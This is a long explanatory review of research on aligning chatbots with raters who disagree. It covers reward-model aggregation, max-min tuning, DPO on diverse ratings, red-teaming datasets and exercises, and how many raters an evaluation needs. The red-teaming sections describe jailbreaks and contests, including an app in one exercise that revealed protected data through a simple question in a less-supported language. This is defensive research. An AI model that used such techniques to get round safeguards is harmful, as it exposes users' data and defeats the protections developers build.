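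Whether tuned models have lost diversity also depends on how one measures it. Lake and colleagues (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that much of the apparent loss occurs because tuned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material and combine in one reply what an untuned model would spread over several. An untuned model might defend a new tax in one reply and attack it in the next, while a tuned model gives both arguments every time. The tuned model's replies are more alike but still cover both views. This is a good reason to count views as well as replies, though it doesn't help when raters want things that one reply can't combine, such as a religious and a secular way of comforting someone.

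### Three things a chatbot could do with disagreement

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims for models that serve people with different values:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views in one reply.
- Steerable pluralism means adopting a particular view when asked to.
- Distributional pluralism means giving different answers as often as a chosen population gives them.

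They argue that standard preference tuning may reduce the last of these, which fits the arithmetic above.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the aims with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets. A model with the first aim would set out the main positions, including exemptions for some drivers. A model with the second might explain what follows if access for people with limited mobility comes first. If half the population wants many more car-free streets, a model with the third aim would support that in half its answers.

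The right aim depends on what the user is doing. A researcher who wants to simulate a survey needs answers in the right proportions. Someone deciding how to vote would benefit more from the arguments, and someone who has already said what matters to them may want help thinking it through. None of these aims suits a question with a known answer, because a range of views would mislead the user.

Steering looks the most attractive for everyday use because users with different preferences can each get what they want. But the developer has to know what each user wants. If the model infers preferences from age or ethnicity, it may rely on stereotypes, as Wu and Bodhwani warn, and the weak results of demographic prompting suggest that these inferences would often be poor. The developer also has to decide which requests the model should refuse regardless of who makes them.

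Developers who tune a model to match a population must decide whose answers to match. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can match the overall split of answers perfectly and still be wrong about every group, just as a classifier can be calibrated for users as a whole but not for any one group. A developer who claims a model represents the public should therefore report how well it matches the groups within it.

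Their review of 70 papers also found that the research is uneven. Only 29 papers tied one of the three aims to data on a defined group of people. Four of these were about presenting a range of views, and none of the four looked separately at countries or social groups. There is therefore little research on whether a chatbot's supposedly balanced answer includes the views that members of a particular minority actually hold.

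### What a single score adds up

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a standard reward model learns when raters want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the model, such as a rater's identity. They prove that the model then ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of replies is equally likely to come up.

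This is not quite majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, while 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Here the rule favours a compromise that nobody dislikes much, so a single reward model does not always match the majority's preference. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have ranked first, so the outcome depends on which alternatives the developer shows raters as well as on what the raters prefer.

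Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Paid raters with no stake in the result may not do this, but an organised group that cared about a chatbot's politics might.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so tuning makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. If 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain ten, mentioning it adds an average of 1.2 units per user, even though most users would prefer not to see it.

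Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so recruiting more raters would not solve this problem. A developer who wants to give weight to strong objections has to ask people how strongly they object, and then decide how much to trust their answers.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. In one version, it predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training fits them to the raters' choices through

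P(a rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version predicts the probability of each of several fixed scores. Both versions learn from ordinary comparisons, so the developer does not need to know who the raters were.

The developer can then tune cautiously by giving each reply a score near the bottom of its range. Suppose reply A has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. B is better on average, but it has a 1% chance of scoring below about −1.7, compared with about 0.8 for A, so a cautious developer would choose A.

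To test this, the researchers used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The data given to the reward models did not show which criterion the raters had used. The researchers measured how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one when the request was a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

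| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters on which reply was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several fixed scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious model nearly halved the failures of the single-score model, but scored two percentage points lower on judging helpfulness. The reduction in failures came from the caution. When the researchers used the average of the predicted range instead, both new models did worse than the single-score model, scoring the harmful reply higher more than 30% of the time.

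This is one of the few results that connect disagreement in the data with resistance to attack. But the disagreement came from two sets of instructions rather than different groups of people, and the researchers tested reward models without tuning a chatbot on them. The method worked because jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, and the two halves of the data conflicted over the same trade-off. Different groups of raters might not disagree about that trade-off.

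A cautious reward model could also make a chatbot bland. A religious reply to a grieving user may please some people greatly and annoy others, so its scores will vary widely and the model will give it a lower reward. The rule that blocks dangerous replies would then also block harmless ones that a minority values. A developer could limit the rule to requests that involve a risk of harm, but would need another way to recognise those requests.

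### Tuning for the worst-served group

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead tune the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. They first show that a single reward model learns an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the data each group supplied. That reward model fits a group less well if the group is smaller or its preferences differ more from everyone else's. They call this an impossibility result, though it amounts to saying that one compromise can't be ideal for groups with different preferences.

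Their method doesn't need demographic labels. It sorts raters by what they choose:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each expected group.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
4. At each stage of tuning, find the group with the lowest average score, and adjust the language model to raise that group's score.

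Sorting raters by their choices makes sense because demographic categories predict individual judgements poorly. But it requires several choices from each rater, and the developer has to decide how many groups to look for.

The main experiments used GPT-4 to simulate raters with different preferences. When two groups supplied equal amounts of data, a single reward model correctly predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second group's 70% of the time. When the first group had ten times as many raters, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than random guessing.

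Chakraborty and colleagues then tuned a model with 7 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original model, according to each group's preferences. Averaged over their three pairs of groups, the tuned models won this often:

| Tuning method | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ratio of 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, ratio of 6 to 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
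| One reward model, ratio of 2 to 1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Max-min tuning helped the smaller group a great deal without hurting the larger one. Balancing the data achieved more than half of that gain, and a developer can do this by recruiting raters evenly from the groups or giving some raters' choices more weight. Each comparison used only 50 test instructions, so the remaining difference of about four points is uncertain, and no real person judged the answers.

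An earlier experiment with GPT-2, a much smaller model, was also a fairly easy case because the groups' preferences were compatible. Four fifths of the simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive, and the rest wanted them to be short. The standard method produced positive but long reviews, whereas max-min tuning produced reviews that were both positive and short. The standard method had therefore ignored the minority unnecessarily, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when satisfying one group makes the output worse for another.

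Max-min tuning can make a model much worse for the majority in order to make it slightly better for a minority. Suppose one version of a chatbot scores 8 with 90% of users and 2 with the other 10%, and another version scores 4 and 3. Max-min tuning chooses the second because its lowest score is higher. This raises the minority's score by one point and halves the majority's. That could be right if a score of 2 meant serious harm, but it would be hard to defend if the two groups merely disagreed about style.

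The scores must also be comparable between groups, and Bradley–Terry scores aren't by default. Only the gaps between scores affect a reward model's predictions, so adding 5 to every score in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged. But it could change which group appears to be worst off, and therefore whom the tuning helps. A developer needs to measure each group's scores from a common reference point, such as the original model's outputs, and the choice of reference point can also change which group the tuning helps.

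### Ratings from 1,095 people

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tuned models on human ratings and measured how the models' replies changed. They recruited people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and excluded about a quarter for failing quality checks, which left 1,095. Each participant rated five replies on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 replies, or 5,475 for each quality. On average, three people rated each reply, and they gave different ratings about 85% of the time.

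All the requests concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A chatbot without safety training had written the replies. It was instructed to write some replies as someone who believes in patriarchy and others as an empathetic person, so they varied widely.

The researchers then used DPO to tune seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, treating higher-rated replies as preferred and lower-rated ones as rejected. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the tuned models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1.

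| Ratings used for tuning | Labels available | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote for each reply | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One random rating for each reply | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | about 260 | 0.039 |

(The last count is an estimate from the 85% rate of disagreement.)

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is informative, and that using it makes models more robust and inclusive. If this were right, it would be the most direct evidence so far that keeping diverse judgements makes a chatbot safer.

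In the table, averaging achieved 95% of the reduction that came from keeping every judgement, even though it replaces the raters' differing judgements with one number, as majority voting does. Ali and colleagues describe averaging and keeping every judgement as comparable. Preserving disagreement in the training data therefore can't have been the main reason these strategies worked.

Using one random rating per reply also preserves disagreement, because across the dataset these ratings contain the same mix of opinions as the full set. But this strategy uses only a third of the ratings, and it did much worse than keeping them all. It also did no better than majority voting with the same number of labels. The advantage of keeping every rating therefore seems to come from having more data.

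Majority voting was also at an unusual disadvantage here. Three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, and when two people disagree there is never a majority. Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random, so many "majority" labels were one randomly chosen rating, which would explain why the two strategies gave such similar results. Averaging did better with the same number of labels, probably because it uses every rating, including how strongly each person felt.

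The result for full agreement is the weakest evidence about disagreement, because that strategy discarded about 85% of the replies. Ali and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that it leaves fewer examples, but they don't give the number of training pairs for each strategy in either the paper or the supplement. A fairer test would use the same number of pairs and the same amount of training for every strategy.

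The comparison of rating scales has a similar weakness. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with the three-point scale and 0.198 with the yes-or-no scale. The yes-or-no version left out every neutral rating, so it had less data and less detail. People also rated only on the five-point scale, and the researchers converted those ratings to the shorter scales afterwards.

### How much was specific to toxicity?

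Ali and colleagues also tuned models on ratings of emotional awareness alone. Toxicity fell by about 0.146 (calculated from the differences they report), the same as when they tuned on one random toxicity rating per reply. Tuning on toxicity ratings also improved emotional awareness, by 0.068, compared with 0.083 for tuning on emotional awareness ratings. Much of the improvement seems to come from learning to prefer decent replies to nasty ones, which models would learn from raters' answers to almost any sensible question.

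Such an improvement was easy to achieve with these models. Other developers had altered or trained all seven to answer without the usual safety restrictions, so there was a lot of toxicity to remove. A company tuning an already polite chatbot would have less room for improvement, and the remaining disagreements would be subtler than a choice between an empathetic reply and a patriarchal one.

A tuned model can become less toxic by giving vague replies, so a lower toxicity score doesn't necessarily mean a better chatbot. Ali and colleagues collected ratings of helpfulness but did not measure whether the tuned models were helpful. They did test the models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy hardly changed after tuning on all the ratings and fell by about one percentage point after tuning on the majority vote, but several models scored close to chance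 before tuning.

The experiment can't show whether the tuned models kept a range of views, because the researchers set them to give the same reply every time to the same request and measured average toxicity. A model that reflected only the majority could have scored the same as one that could express several views. The arithmetic of DPO is a reason to expect that the models reflected only the majority, since training can still make a model favour the more popular reply even when all the ratings are kept in the data.

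The optimisation method mattered more than most of the choices about ratings. When the researchers tuned models for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several of the model's replies at once, reduced it by 0.020. That gap is larger than the one between keeping all the ratings and using a majority vote. A developer who changed both the raters and the tuning method could easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

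### Whose feedback changed what

The study also compared models tuned on ratings from different groups, with the same number of ratings from each.

| Feedback compared | Measure | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals, compared with conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| White raters, compared with Black raters | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

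All three differences were statistically significant, so the choice of raters affected the models' behaviour, but the effects were small. The gap between models tuned on women's feedback and those tuned on men's was about a seventh of the reduction that came from tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings.

The gender difference is in the direction the ratings would suggest. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving the same reply a higher toxicity rating. (The paper describes this as men finding replies "18% less toxic", but a change in odds isn't a change in the rating itself.) A model tuned on women's ratings then produced less of the content that women had objected to more often than men had.

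For emotional awareness, models tuned on feedback from the groups that gave higher ratings scored lower. Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters of giving a higher rating, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. Perhaps these groups accepted a wider range of replies as emotionally aware, so their ratings distinguished less between good and bad replies. Adding raters from an underrepresented group can therefore lower a model's score on a quality the developer wants to improve.

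This doesn't mean that their feedback made the model worse. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies for emotional awareness, and its scores may reflect standards closer to those of liberal or White raters. If so, a model tuned on Black raters' feedback would score lower because it had learned a different standard. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 replies, too few to rule this out. The best test would be to ask Black and White raters to judge both models.

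The 0.035 difference in toxicity scores may likewise mean that women's feedback makes a model safer for everyone, or that GPT-4o-mini's toxicity ratings are closer to women's.

Ali and colleagues write that inclusive approaches "enhance safety outcomes" instead of trading safety against inclusion. Their results for individual groups do not support this very well. Going by the table, someone who wanted only the lowest toxicity score would ask women and leave men out. There may be other good reasons to include both, such as fairness to the people who will use the chatbot.

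Developers can also tune a model on written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Ali and colleagues object that fixing the principles in advance bypasses people's disagreements and may impose a narrow set of values. This objection is fair when a few employees write the principles, but the public can help write them, and anyone can read a published list and argue with it. By contrast, nobody can tell from a chatbot's replies whether its raters were mostly men or mostly women, and users usually can't find out another way because most providers disclose little about their human feedback.

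## Who writes the test prompts

Raters can judge only what a model has produced, which depends on the prompts it was given. All the prompts in Ali and colleagues' experiment concerned gender, so even a perfectly representative pool of raters could not have shown how the models respond to prompts about caste. To find failures before users do, developers rely on red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system produce harmful outputs.

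The case for involving many kinds of people in this work combines three claims:

- Varied authors find different failures.
- They find more failures for the same effort.
- Training on their prompts makes a model safer on prompts it has not seen.

A collection of unusual prompts may have taken much effort to write and still teach a model nothing beyond those prompts, so claims about the effort and claims about what the model learns need separate evidence.

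### Open contests and assigned subjects

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public competition that later supplied DIVE's images collected its harmless-looking prompts. Each prompt produced up to 12 images from five models. Participants could submit any harmful image they spotted, with notes on the type of harm, the people it affected and how the prompt worked. Five trained safety raters then checked each submission, giving developers labelled examples for testing image generators and filters.

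Opening a contest to everyone doesn't guarantee varied authors. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted anything, and one person supplied about 37% of the submissions. Website traffic suggests that more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave participants more direction. For each conversation with a chatbot, software generated an instruction that could specify which rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and which demographic group to target. This spreads the work evenly over the risks the developer has listed.

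*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) replaced human prompt writers with a language model. The model listed dangerous activities, text formats and regions of the world, then combined them into prompts. Developers can edit the lists to suit their product, and the combinations label the prompts by the subjects they cover.

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) describes the Aya red-teaming dataset, for which paid native speakers of eight languages wrote the prompts. They marked each harm as "global" if people anywhere would recognise it, or "local" if recognising it required knowledge of a culture or its history, as with prejudice against the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines.

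Governments have since organised their own exercises. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reviews three of the largest public ones, two in the United States and one in Singapore. Participants in the Singapore exercise imitated ordinary users and looked for cultural bias in four language models, according to the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). A second edition, covered in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), tested whether simulated apps would reveal protected data.

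| Collection or exercise | Who wrote the prompts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Nibbler, first round | 88 volunteers | 1,518 pairs of prompt and image |
| STAR | 225 people in the United States, in English | 8,360 conversations |
| AART | A language model, in English | 3,269 prompts |
| Aya red-teaming data | Native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino | 7,419 prompts |
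| Singapore, 2024 | 54 experts from nine countries and 308 people online, in English and nine regional languages | 5,313 flagged responses |
| Singapore, 2026 | Over 80 people from 14 countries, in English and regional languages | Seven challenges |

### Different failures

Volunteers find failures that automatic filters miss. Of the prompts submitted to Adversarial Nibbler, 32.8% passed the text filters but were judged unsafe by human raters. Quaye and colleagues counted a prompt or image as safe only if at least three of its five raters called it safe. Another 43.9% of the prompts passed both the filters and the raters, yet 64% of the resulting images were unsafe. A filter that checks only the prompt could hardly stop those images without also blocking prompts that people find harmless. Filters that checked the images did better, but still missed about one harmful image in seven.

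Participants submitted only prompts that had made an image generator fail, and the generators date from 2023 or earlier, so these figures are not ordinary failure rates. The figures also can't show that different people find different failures, because the participants were anonymous and nobody could compare, for example, what Indian and American participants had found.

The Singapore exercise of 2024 provides better evidence. Experts from each country first chose the biases that mattered most there. The Indian experts added caste to the list, and the Korean experts added physical appearance. In one test, a model wrote a scene about three Singaporean prisoners, in which the gambler had a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A participant flagged it for repeating stereotypes about race and vice. A tester who didn't know the stereotypes would probably have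 seen nothing wrong with the names.

In the Aya data, the people who wrote the prompts marked 34% of them as local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The differences between languages may partly reflect how each writer understood "local". Still, a list of prompts translated from English would be unlikely to include one about the Badjao.

It is harder to show that the prompt writers' backgrounds mattered more than their instructions. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of conversations from STAR and two earlier red-teaming exercises into 20 subjects. In STAR, 56% of the sampled conversations fell under gender and race bias, racism, or medicine, broadly in line with the instructions. At a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference, passwords and private data were among the most common subjects. The prompt writers, chatbots and rules all differed between these exercises,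 but the instructions are the most obvious explanation for the difference in subjects.

Good instructions can also reveal failures that depend on a combination of characteristics. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant differences in how often the chatbot produced hate or stereotypes when they looked at race and gender separately. When they considered both together, the chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Any group of prompt writers might have found this if their instructions had told them to try the combinations.

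AART tests how much variety is possible when no humans write the prompts. About 41% of its prompts contained a region's name from the researchers' list, compared with less than 3% in four older collections. This comparison favors AART, because the researchers had put the same names into its instructions and the older collections served other purposes. A manual check of 120 prompts is more convincing, as 97% referred to the intended region, often through a specific place. But naming a place doesn't require knowing what would hurt people there, and Radharapu and colleagues did not count the failures their prompts caused.

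A narrow panel of raters can also discard harms that a varied group of prompt writers finds. Participants in Adversarial Nibbler labelled 407 images as stereotyped or biased, but a majority of raters applied that label to only three. For sexual images, the figures were 821 and 769. The participants may have been too quick to see bias, or the raters may have missed it. Either way, participants earned points for each rater who considered the prompt safe and the image unsafe, so the scoring encouraged them to look for harms that this panel would recognise.

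A varied group may still overlook ordinary failures if everyone in it is trying to attack the system. Weidinger and colleagues also sorted 3,165 conversations that real users had flagged for bad chatbot behaviour. Almost a third concerned advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% (88 of 11,626) of the conversations from the three red-teaming exercises. Some of the users' complaints may have had nothing to do with safety, but a developer who wants to know how a chatbot fails people who ask for advice should collect such conversations too.

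### More failures for the same effort

Varied authors could find more distinct failures between them, even if they are no better at red teaming individually. Suppose that two people each find 30 failures in a day. If they think alike and 25 of their failures are the same, they have found 35 different failures between them. If they think differently and only five are the same, they have found 55.

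When the instructions named a demographic group, members of that group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders the other half, and STAR compared their success rates.

| | Members of the group | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot broke the intended rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Chatbot broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The p-values imply that members' true success rate at breaking the intended rule could be anywhere from about nine percentage points lower than outsiders' to three points higher. For breaking any rule, the range runs from one point lower to 13 points higher. An advantage for members is therefore possible, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a large one. (Group membership mattered more clearly for judging the results. Raters from the targeted group reported broken rules in 45% of cases, compared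 with 38% or 39% for outsiders in the paper's tables, although its text gives 30%.)

Participants spent 1,614 hours on the 8,360 conversations, or about 12 minutes on each. If attacks on demographic groups took the average time, members of those groups needed roughly 45 minutes for each success against the intended rule, and outsiders roughly 40. Weidinger and colleagues did not report how many distinct failures each side found, so each may still have found failures that the other missed.

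The results from Singapore look more favourable to varied authors, but they don't measure effort. In the in-person part of the 2024 exercise, graders confirmed 49.2% of the English responses that participants had flagged as biased and 67.2% of those in regional languages. These percentages leave out attempts that participants didn't flag. The prompts and graders also differed between languages. Staff affiliated with IMDA graded the English responses, while each country's appointed grader handled its own language. The models may have been more biased in regional languages, the participants may have written better prompts in them, or the graders may have been less strict.

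IMDA also reports that 86.1% of the confirmed failures took only one prompt, and concludes that bias is easy to elicit. That may be true, but the scoring rules favoured short attempts. Participants earned three points for a failure that took one prompt, one point for a failure that took three prompts, and nothing for longer conversations. The organisers chose these rules because single prompts are easier to turn into a benchmark. A benchmark made from them will be a poor test of how a model behaves late in a long conversation.

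In the 2026 exercise, apps tended to reveal data sooner in languages that nobody had tuned them for. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract protected data from an app in English, but only one simple question in Khmer. These are initial observations, and someone who had already succeeded in English would have known what to look for. In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA official says that safeguards which appear robust in English "can quietly fail" when users switch languages or use regional slang.

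If this pattern holds, a developer can find many failures cheaply by recruiting people who speak neglected languages. The case for recruiting them would then be stronger than the case, based on STAR's evidence, for matching prompt writers to demographic groups within one country.

### Training on the prompts

Finding a failure helps users only if the developer can fix it, preferably along with similar failures that nobody has found yet. Aakanksha and colleagues tried this in six of the Aya languages:

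1. They drew 100 prompts in each language from the red-teaming data, half global and half local.
2. A language model, Command R+, rewrote these prompts to produce many more.
3. Two language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer.
4. The researchers mixed the resulting pairs with ordinary requests, so that safety examples made up about 15% of the training data.
5. They trained a version of Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate the preferred answers, then tuned it with DPO.

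People wrote only the initial prompts. AI models wrote the variations and the answers, and GPT-4 decided which answers were better. The native speakers could therefore influence which subjects the model learned about, but not what counted as a good answer.

The trained model gave 54.7% fewer harmful replies to a common set of prompts translated from English, according to GPT-4's ratings. On the prompts that native speakers wrote, the reduction ranged from 32% in French to 79% in Arabic. However, harmful replies to the local French prompts became more common.

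Native speakers who checked a sample found more harm than GPT-4 did. They judged 56.7% of the original model's replies harmful and 30.5% of the trained model's, while GPT-4's figures were 30.8% and 14.4%. Training therefore cut harmful replies by nearly half by the speakers' standard too, but left about twice as many as GPT-4 reported. (The speakers judged each prompt and reply together, so a nasty prompt may have made some replies seem worse.)

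These results are good evidence that safety training with multilingual prompts can work. They are weaker evidence that it works on unfamiliar prompts, because the training examples were variations on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts. The same people wrote both sets of prompts from the same list of harms. Someone with a different idea of what to ask might still find many failures.

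Aakanksha and colleagues came closer to testing unfamiliar prompts by training models on only one kind of harm. The table gives the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful. The original model's figures are calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

| Safety examples used in training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
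| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

A model trained only on global harms also became much safer on local ones, and vice versa. So the training taught the model something more general than a list of forbidden subjects, though some of the improvement may have come from the ordinary requests that made up most of the training data.

Training on local harms alone gave the best results on both kinds of prompt. This is encouraging for anyone who wants more prompts from local authors, but it is too early to conclude that local variety caused the improvement, because adding local examples to global ones hardly changed the results. When the researchers used only imitation, without DPO, results from the three sets of examples differed by at most two percentage points. Differences between training runs could explain part of the advantage.

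The experiment also lacked a comparison with prompts from less varied authors. A developer could make that comparison by training one copy of a model on prompts from a single country and another copy on the same number of prompts from many countries. People who wrote none of the training prompts would then write the test prompts.

Such a test should include harmless questions about the same subjects. In the Aya experiment, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original model's on 71% of general requests. But the researchers had chosen those requests to be free of cultural nuance, so a model that refused every question about the Badjao could have scored just as well.

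## How many ratings a trustworthy evaluation needs

Even with good test prompts, a model's score depends partly on which people judged its replies. The raters are a sample, and another sample might have given a different score. An evaluation is reproducible if a second team, using new raters and new items chosen in the same way, would reach the same conclusion. How many ratings this takes depends on what the developer wants to conclude.

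### The luck of a small panel

Suppose that 70% of a population would call a reply safe and 30% would call it unsafe. A panel of five people drawn at random returns the opposite verdict if three, four or all five of them come from the 30%:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.1323 + 0.0284 + 0.0024 = 0.163

(The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four members say "unsafe".) The panel therefore contradicts the population about 16% of the time, even if nobody on it makes a mistake. The chance of a wrong majority depends on the size of the panel and on how divided people are:

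| Population that says "safe" | 3 raters | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 1% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 70% | 22% | 16% | 2% | almost 0 |
| 55% | 43% | 41% | 31% | 16% |

When people are split 70–30 on a reply, adding raters quickly makes the majority vote reliable. When they are split 55–45, a majority vote of even 101 raters picks the less popular side about one time in six. For such a reply, knowing that people are nearly evenly divided is more useful than knowing which side is slightly ahead.

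How often this happens across a whole test set depends on how divided people are about each item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) estimated this division for DICES-350 by fitting a statistical distribution to the raters' verdicts. With "unsure" verdicts left out, the distribution implies that on average 65% of people would call a reply safe, and that this share typically varies by about 16 percentage points between conversations. On conversations like these, a vote among five raters would contradict the population's majority about 21% of the time.

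### The keynote's ambiguous conversations

In a NeurIPS keynote, Aroyo compared results from different panel sizes for the same 350 conversations. With 123 raters, about 20% of the conversations had very similar numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes, according to AIhub. The share was between 23% and 35% with 20 to 50 raters, and around 40% or more with fewer than 20.

The conversations didn't become more ambiguous when the panel shrank, so the rise must come from sampling, from the rule for calling a vote close, or from both. AIhub's article gives no exact rule, but we can use the distribution from *Forest vs Tree* to calculate what chance would produce under two plausible rules. The first counts a vote as close if between 43% and 57% of raters say "safe". The second counts it as close if the usual 5% significance test can't rule out an even split.

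| Raters | Reported | Expected, 43–57% rule | Expected, significance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | about 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 50 | 23% | 19% | 41% |
| 20 | 35% | 20% | 58% |

Under the first rule, some replies that most people consider safe get a nearly tied vote by chance, but about as many replies that divide people get a clear majority. For example, if a population is split exactly in half, five raters still vote 4–1 or 5–0 about 38% of the time. Because these errors roughly cancel out, the total number counted as divisive hardly changes.

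Under the second rule, smaller panels need a more lopsided vote to rule out an even split. A panel of 123 raters needs 73 votes on one side (59%), while a panel of 20 needs 15 (75%). With 20 raters, the share of votes counted as close more than doubles, even though people's opinions are the same.

The reported rise lies between these two results, so sampling noise could explain all of it if the rule was stricter for small panels. The 40% figure is therefore not evidence that two in five conversations are truly ambiguous. The figure from 123 raters is the most trustworthy and is still high enough to matter.

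### Scoring a model against individuals

A larger panel gives a more stable majority label, but a model that matches that label perfectly can still disagree with many people. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed scoring models against individual raters' judgements instead. The method first accounts for raters' inconsistency, so that models aren't penalised for raters' accidental errors.

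They define a rater's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. The method estimates how common each primary label is, here for a comment that six of ten raters call toxic:

1. Find out how often raters contradict themselves. On comments with a similar split, people who saw the same comment twice changed their answer 29.1% of the time.
2. Convert this into f, the chance that a single answer is not the rater's primary label. Two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so 2f(1 − f) = 0.291 and f is about 0.177.
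3. Correct the observed split. If s is the share of people whose primary label is "toxic", then 0.6 = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f, which gives s = (0.6 − 0.177) / (1 − 0.354) ≈ 0.65.
4. Draw many individual labels in these proportions and compare the model's answer with each of them.

The correction changes a 60–40 split to about 65–35. A classifier that calls this comment toxic agrees with about 65% of people, which is the most that any single answer can agree with.

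Gordon and colleagues applied the method to a collection of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. They tested a popular classifier and an imaginary "oracle" that always gives the majority label. The scores include ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one.

| | Against majority labels | Against individuals |
|---|---|---|
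| Classifier: ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Classifier: precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Classifier: recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |
| Oracle: ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.734 |
| Oracle: precision | 1.0 | 0.774 |
| Oracle: recall | 1.0 | 0.494 |

The classifier's precision hardly changed, but its recall fell from 83% to 50%, which means it missed half of the individual judgements that a comment was toxic. The oracle missed just as many, all from people who objected to a comment that the majority accepted. Training a classifier to match the majority more closely would therefore not help these people.

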